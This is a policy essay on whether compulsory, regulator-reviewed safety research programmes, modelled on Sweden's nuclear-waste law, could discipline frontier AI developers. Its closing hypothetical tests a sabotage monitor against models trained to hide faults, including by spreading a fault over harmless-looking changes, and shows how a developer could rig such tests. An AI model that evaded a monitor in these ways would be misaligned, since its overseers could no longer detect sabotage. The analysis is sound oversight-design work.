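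OpenAI once announced a safety research project with a defined problem, a deadline and resources. In July 2023 it formed a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that OpenAI was giving the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

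Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it had never received close to 20 per cent. Kahn relied on about half a dozen unnamed sources, but Leike's complaint fits their account, and OpenAI did not publish figures to refute it.

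After senators asked about the pledge, Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This differed from the original pledge, which concerned one research problem and a fixed amount of computing power that would soon be a small part of what OpenAI owned or rented. The later commitment applied to a larger total, but could presumably include routine safety work on products.

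Neither version set a yearly schedule or defined what counted, so even someone with access to OpenAI's accounts might have struggled to tell whether it had kept its word. The team also had other problems. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 with Sutskever's support and reinstated him within days, and other groups in the company wanted the same scarce chips. But no outsider was responsible for checking how much computing power the team had received, and the shortfall became public only after the team's leaders had left.

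### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 outsiders gained much better access to two of the developers. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that some regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

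OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
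|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope for each organisation |
| Right to publish | Yes; no veto by Anthropic | Yes |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information; request delays |
| Power to require research | None | None |

An evaluator with an employee's access might notice that a safety team has lost its computing power or that a promised study has stopped. The evaluator could then publish this while there was still time to act, if the topic fell within its scope and the information was not confidential. However, the companies grant this access voluntarily and chose their evaluators. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

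### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make some of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a US law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole field. The proposal goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

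Under the first two principles, a developer would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or used one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The embedded evaluators would examine a developer's safety practices and risk controls, so they might see its research, but Amodei does not propose letting them direct it.

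The speed limit and the wider pacing rule concern research on capabilities, not safety. Developers might have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give safety researchers more time with each model. The developer would still decide how many people worked on safety during the wait and what they worked on.

Anthropic has already taken smaller steps of this kind. After training a model, it now waits 14 days before letting that model do research on making later models more capable. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. This delay is a rare public example of a developer changing its main timetable for safety work, although the only evidence of Anthropic's reasons is its own account.

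### Has anyone proposed a compulsory research programme?

Nobody appears to have proposed a duty like section 12 that would require AI developers to regularly submit a safety research programme for a regulator to review. The best-known proposals on research have been about funding. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, but left them to choose which problems to work on.

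A California bill comes closest to making such spending compulsory. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development, and delay the use of new models in that research. Large developers would also publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*).

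Figures like these would have settled much of the argument about OpenAI's pledge, but they would not show whether the research was any good. A developer could meet a spending minimum with easy projects, or by relabelling existing work as safety research, since training a model to follow instructions reliably serves customers as well as safety. The bill seems to give the state no say over which safety problems a developer studies.

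Other pending proposals concern access and testing. AB 1, introduced in California on the same day, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the requirement is part of an economic development bill whose House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

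The table compares the main duties with section 12 of the Nuclear Activities Act and the rules that support it.

| Element | Section 12 in Sweden | EU code of practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic's voluntary policy | SB 27, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to do safety research | Yes, under section 11: whatever safe disposal needs | None | None | None; the company sets its own goals | Minimum spending on safety and security |
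| Research plan | All measures needed, with at least six years in detail | None; safeguards needed at each risk level | None | Dated goals, the latest less than nine months ahead | None; accounts of computing power |
| Frequency | Every three years | Framework reassessed yearly | Framework updated yearly | Goals revised at any time; risk reports every three to six months | Monthly reports |
| Outside review | SSM, after a consultation | The AI Office | No review of research | External review of some risk reports; embedded evaluators | Independent verification of the figures |
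| Who can require different research | The government, through conditions | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | The state could limit research on capabilities |

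## Whether compulsory programme reviews would discipline AI safety research

A duty modelled on section 12 would make each frontier AI developer submit a safety research programme at fixed intervals. An agency would review it, and the state could attach conditions. Nobody has tried this with AI, so the case for it is an argument by analogy with Sweden, which needs five premises:

1. The party that creates the hazard controls the research on it.
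2. There is an agreed end against which a reviewer can judge progress.
3. The reviewer can tell a good programme from a poor one.
4. Ignoring a condition is costly, because the company still needs a licence and money.
5. The field moves slowly enough for a review to finish before the plan is out of date.

If these conditions made the reviews work in Sweden and also hold for AI, similar reviews should work for AI. The Swedish reviews steered research only some of the time, which weakens the argument. They probably changed the purpose of SR 97, the safety assessment SKB produced before drilling, but SSM's comments on SFL have had little visible effect. Each premise can therefore be checked against a success and a failure.

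### Who controls the research

The first premise was nearly true in Sweden. SKB does the research, holds the data and writes the programme. The main exception was copper, which outside chemists could test cheaply, whereas drilling deep boreholes is expensive.

AI safety research divides in a similar way. Anyone can test a released model, and researchers can study the inner workings of models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But outsiders need a developer's cooperation to test its unreleased models, or to train its best model in two different ways and see which version is safer. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that even when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they concentrated on models that were already public.

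So the premise holds for the research where a compulsory programme would add the most. For questions that universities can answer, a public research budget would be more direct.

Sweden's spent fuel already exists, and someone has to work out how to dispose of it even if the reactors never run again, whereas an AI developer creates much of the hazard when it next decides to train or use a model. A state that doubts the developer's research can therefore tell it to wait. Sweden had that option in 1977, when the Stipulation Act required owners of new reactors to show how they would handle the waste before starting the reactors. This suggests tying a research condition to the next model, which is closer to the 1977 Act than to section 12.

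### What counts as progress

Swedish law sets the goal of safe disposal of all the waste. Radiation limits help to define "safe", and anyone can count the facilities that still lack a licence. The goal also implies some dates. In its opinion on Fud 2025, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten wrote that SKB should try to dispose of the long-lived waste from the last reactors to close without storing it first. Once the owners have decided when those reactors will close, it is fairly easy to work out when SFL should be ready.

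As stated, the second premise is false for AI, because AI safety research has no comparable end. Specialists disagree about how much control over a model is enough, and they have no numerical standard equivalent to a radiation limit. There is also no final facility to build, because a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on the next.

A review may work without agreement on the final aim. Agreement on safe disposal did not settle the dispute about copper, and SSM's most useful comments concerned specific open questions, such as the combined effect of radiation and sulphide on copper. An AI developer could write a dated list of open questions, like the one the Swiss government required from Nagra, even if nobody agreed on the final aim.

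Anthropic's research goals suggest that a review would work better for misuse filters and security than for alignment, which may need it more. One goal was to get round the company's own misuse filters better than outside participants could. It had a clear test, and readers could see that the company had passed it. The alignment goal was harder to check, and the company retired it. This evidence is thin because it covers only seven goals at one company.

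### Whether a reviewer could judge the plans

SSM has shown that a reviewer can find specific gaps. It noticed, for example, that SKB was studying clay mainly for the spent fuel repository, although the clay would serve a different function in SFL. There is much less evidence that SSM's overall verdicts distinguish good programmes from poor ones, because no programme has ever failed.

A new AI agency would start from a weaker position than SSM. SSM knows SKB's work from decades of supervision and licensing, and the basic chemistry of copper stays the same from one programme to the next. AI safety is a young field whose specialists disagree about which research will matter, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies the agency would review.

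The agency could check some things without judging which research is best, such as whether a developer had carried out the studies it promised, reported the ones that failed, and given its researchers their staff and computing power. With access to OpenAI's accounts and a clear definition of what counted, the agency could have found the superalignment team's shortfall in computing power while the team still existed.

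The agency could bring in outside reviewers for harder judgements, as SKI did for SR 97. It could also ask for public comments. Few of the organisations that commented in Sweden examined the research itself. A consultation on AI might attract more expert criticism, since far more people work on language models than on canister corrosion, but that is a guess.

### What a developer would lose by ignoring a condition

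The Swedish record is clearest on the fourth premise. SKB produced a safety assessment when it wanted to start drilling, and more evidence on copper when a court was holding up its permit. It has been slow on SFL, where delay does it little harm.

SKB's research also has protected funding. SKB (2025) quotes the preparatory works of the Financing Act, under which supervision should ensure that the owners have funded their duties under sections 10 to 12. Those duties include the research programme. SKB's *Plan 2025* (2025) is the basis for the fees the owners will pay from 2027 to 2029 and for the collateral they must provide. At AI developers, by contrast, safety researchers compete with product teams for money and computing power.

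Nor do developers face a licence that depends on their research, so the fourth premise is mostly false for AI today.

A legislature could change that, and AI developers would probably then be under more pressure than SKB is now. They are in a hurry, as SKB was in 2000, and could lose customers over a two-month delay. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model over unacceptable risks, so a legislature could add a research condition to that decision.

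The political obstacles are large. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press) that President Trump rejected the developers' calls for regulation in September and that Republicans have largely taken the same position. Developers can also train models in another country, whereas the owner of a Swedish reactor cannot move its fuel abroad. A state would still have some leverage over any developer that wanted to sell to its residents.

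### 261 days against the speed of AI

The review of Fud 2025 took 261 days, in three stages of roughly equal length.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From submission to the end of the consultation | 30 September to 31 December 2025 | 92 |
| The rest of SSM's review | 31 December 2025 to 27 March 2026 | 86 |
| The government's decision | 27 March to 18 June 2026 | 83 |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published within weeks of SKB's submission, tested whether AI systems could do real freelance work. It used 240 projects, in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

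Mazeika and colleagues also found that AI systems' scores were rising steadily. If the best score rose by only one percentage point a month, it would reach about 11 per cent after 261 days and 38.5 per cent after the three years between two Fud programmes.

This calculation suggests that AI systems could change a great deal during one Swedish review. Even a measured rise in the index would not show how quickly a safety research plan goes out of date, because the index measures paid work, not the problems of controlling a model. Some of those problems have lasted. In 2023 OpenAI asked its superalignment team how to control systems much smarter than people, and the question was still open when OpenAI disbanded the team. But a test of one model's filters may be of little use for judging the next model. The questions seem likely to last longer than the methods and results, so a review could set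 questions for a year or more but would have to update the tests much more often.

The review could also be faster. In Sweden the final decision came 83 days after SSM gave its opinion, and an agency that made the decision itself could save most of that time. A shorter consultation would save more time, but outside experts need time to write useful comments. SSM also needed a dozen people for one programme, so an agency reviewing five or six developers would need a much larger staff. A three-year cycle is probably too slow for AI, but it is unknown whether a cycle of a few months would leave enough time for serious review.

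### Rivals instead of joint owners

Sweden's reactor owners can plan together because their situations are similar. Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, the inquiry on waste from new reactors, explains that they all ran large light-water reactors, produced similar waste and needed the same facilities at about the same time. They share SKB's costs and results, and none of them gains customers when an experiment goes badly.

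AI developers sell competing products. If one of them moves computing power from products to safety, only its own products suffer, while its rivals can read the published results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in which competition pushes developers to put safety second. A legal duty would help because it would apply to every developer in the state's jurisdiction, although developers outside it could still gain an advantage.

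The Swedish debate about new reactors produced two models for companies that may have less in common. The inquiry proposed that each owner write its own programme and that all of them submit at the same time, so that SSM could send the programmes out for comment together and look for research that several owners needed. The amount of research would depend on uncertainty, so a company with an untested disposal method would have to do more. The Geological Survey of Sweden (SGU) instead argued in its response to the inquiry, *SOU 2025:104* (2025), that the proposed national waste organisation should write the programme and take charge of the research, partly because the future owners would differ in size and might compete. Each owner would pay according to its needs.

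Separate programmes look like the better starting point for AI. A central research organisation would need access to every developer's unreleased models, which the developers would resist. Requiring more research where there is more uncertainty also suits AI, since a company that trained a much more capable model by a new method would have to do more research than one that made a small change to an old model. The survey's proposal makes more sense for questions that all developers share, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A fee on all developers could pay for that work.

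### The antitrust problem

A joint programme could also conflict with American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

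The suit is about the pace of development, and its claims are only allegations. But the distinction between research and pace also matters for a joint programme. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A federal law on cooperative research requires courts to weigh the benefits and harms of joint research that qualifies, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output.

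Several developers could therefore probably defend a joint study of how models hide their abilities. Their position would be much weaker if they also agreed to hold back their next models until the study was finished. Yet in Sweden, making the next step wait for the research seems to have worked best.

The state could avoid most of this problem by imposing the wait itself. Each developer would submit its own programme, and the agency would set conditions without asking rivals to agree to them. Even the plaintiffs might accept this. According to Huamani, they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Rivals could still use published research plans to coordinate their release dates, so the agency would have to keep those dates confidential.

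Joint studies would still benefit from clearer rules. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, while Altman said the work did not have to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Felstead suggests smaller steps. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024, or a developer could ask the department in advance for its view of a particular project.

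### Secret plans

A good safety research plan may reveal what the next model can do, which competitors would like to know, and where its safeguards are weak, which would interest people who want to misuse it. SKB has no competitor in Sweden, but even it does not regard all its files as open to every supervisor. It has pointed out that some of its documents concern matters outside supervision under the Financing Act, such as work its owners pay for directly.

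The obvious solution is to write a full version for the agency and a shorter one for the public, but this could leave outside experts unable to judge the programme. When SKB shortened its account of the licensed facilities in Fud 2025, several expert bodies said they could no longer judge its choices. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten nevertheless told the government that the programme gave the openness the law intended. The agency could see SKB's internal reports, so it may have been poorly placed to judge how much others could see.

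A small independent panel with access to both versions could decide what to remove from the public one. The public version should at least give the questions, the deadlines and the agency's verdict on each condition. No arrangement for secret models can fully replace the kind of challenge the KTH chemists made, though, because outsiders would have less to work with. The chemists knew what SKB's canisters were made of and could test the same metal.

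### Everyone using the same method

Reviews may also help to lock in one method, as critics say happened with KBS-3. Sweden needs only one repository for its spent fuel, so settling on one design saves money. Lock-in is more dangerous for AI in one respect, because having several developers use different safety methods gives the public some protection. A failure at one developer can warn the others before their own methods fail. If an agency led them all to use the same method, they would all miss the same problems.

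This could happen without the agency ordering it. If its staff liked one way of monitoring models and found programmes that used it easier to approve, each developer's safest route to approval would be to copy the last programme that passed.

To reduce the risk, conditions could specify a question and a test but leave the method to the developer. The Swedish inquiry thought that a company developing a new way to dispose of its waste might also have to keep an established alternative open until it had to choose. An AI developer could likewise keep a second line of research going until it had good evidence for the first. But SKB responded to general requests about boreholes with desk studies, so the agency would have to say what the second line must include.

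### A design for an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Northmere has to submit a programme every six months. It must describe the next twelve months in detail, so that consecutive plans overlap as they do in Sweden. Each programme contains:

- the questions Northmere must answer before it can trust its safeguards with a stronger model
- a study, a deadline, staff and computing power for each question
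- the result that would count as failure, and what Northmere would do then
- the outcome of every study in the previous programme, including those it abandoned
- a second approach to the question on which its safety depends most.

The agency has 60 days to consult, publish an opinion and set binding conditions. It starts an early review, covering only the affected conditions, if Northmere has a serious safety incident, drops a required study, or trains a model that can do much more research without help than its previous model.

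If Northmere misses a condition, it may not let its next model do research unless a person approves every change the model makes to the company's code. If it refuses to carry out a required study, it pays a daily fine and the agency commissions the study from someone else. Northmere pays for that study from a deposit, much as Swedish reactor owners provide collateral for their waste costs.

The parts of this design do not all have the same support.

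| Part of the design | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Published opinions, with a check on each condition | SSM has done this, and outsiders have used its documents to look for unanswered comments | Shown to be workable in Sweden |
| The next step waits for the research | SR 97 and the court's objection on copper | Inferred from a few Swedish cases |
| Conditions that name a test | SKB's desk studies of boreholes, which met more general requests | Inferred from SKB's behaviour |
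| Separate programmes that the agency reviews together | The Swedish inquiry's proposal, which SSM and the Geological Survey criticised | Inferred; untried |
| Six months between programmes and 60 days for a review | The speed of AI compared with the Swedish review | Guessed |
| The size of the fine and the deposit | None | Guessed |

### Two cycles at Northmere

Northmere submits its first programme on 1 February. Its main safeguard is a monitor, a smaller AI model that checks the larger model's work for sabotage, such as a hidden fault in code. Northmere promises in the programme to "continue evaluating" the monitor. The agency finds this too vague, because the rest of Northmere's safety case depends on the monitor catching a model that is trying to avoid detection.

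On 2 April the agency sets a condition. By 1 July, Northmere must use three different methods to train three models that sabotage programming tasks and hide it. An outside evaluator will mix 200 sabotaged tasks from each model with honest work. The monitor must catch at least 90 per cent of each model's sabotage and raise a false alarm on no more than 1 per cent of the honest tasks.

Northmere reports the results on time. The monitor stayed within the limit for false alarms and caught 196 of the first model's 200 sabotaged tasks, 194 of the second's and 168 of the third's. It caught 93 per cent overall, but only 84 per cent for the third model. Northmere would have passed if the condition had been based on the average.

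In its second programme, on 1 August, Northmere explains that the third model spread each fault over several harmless-looking changes, and it plans to make the monitor read longer stretches of work. The agency publishes its opinion on 30 September. It accepts the plan, finds that Northmere has not met the condition, and applies the restriction on the next model. It also orders a new test of the third kind of sabotage by 15 January, this time with 1,000 tasks.

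Northmere finishes training its next model on 10 November and finds that the model can do far more research without help than the last one. This triggers an early review. The agency had planned to use a saboteur made from the older model, but that saboteur could now be too easy to catch. On 1 December the agency changes the condition to require Northmere to make the saboteur from the new model.

In January the monitor catches 930 of the 1,000 sabotaged tasks, or 93 per cent, and again stays within the false-alarm limit. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is clearly above 90 per cent. The evaluator confirms the count, and the agency lifts the restriction.

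The condition added a test of the monitor against hidden sabotage, which Northmere had not planned. The test did not prove that the monitor was safe, because a model that Northmere has trained to commit sabotage may behave differently from one that has developed the tendency by itself, just as copper in pure water may behave differently from a canister in wet clay.

### How Northmere could comply on paper

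Northmere trains the sabotaging models itself, so it could make them easy to catch. It could use three training methods that differ in name but leave the same telltale phrases in the models' work, then adjust the monitor to look for those phrases. The monitor would catch nearly all the sabotage, and Northmere would meet every term of the condition while learning almost nothing about how well its safeguard works.

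The agency could make this harder by letting the evaluator choose one of the training methods and keep it secret from the team that built the monitor. An evaluator with an employee's access could also check the training records to see whether Northmere had discarded saboteurs that were too good. Both measures work only if someone thinks of the trick. If the agency missed it in April, it could rewrite the condition in September, whereas SSM would normally have to wait three years for the next programme.
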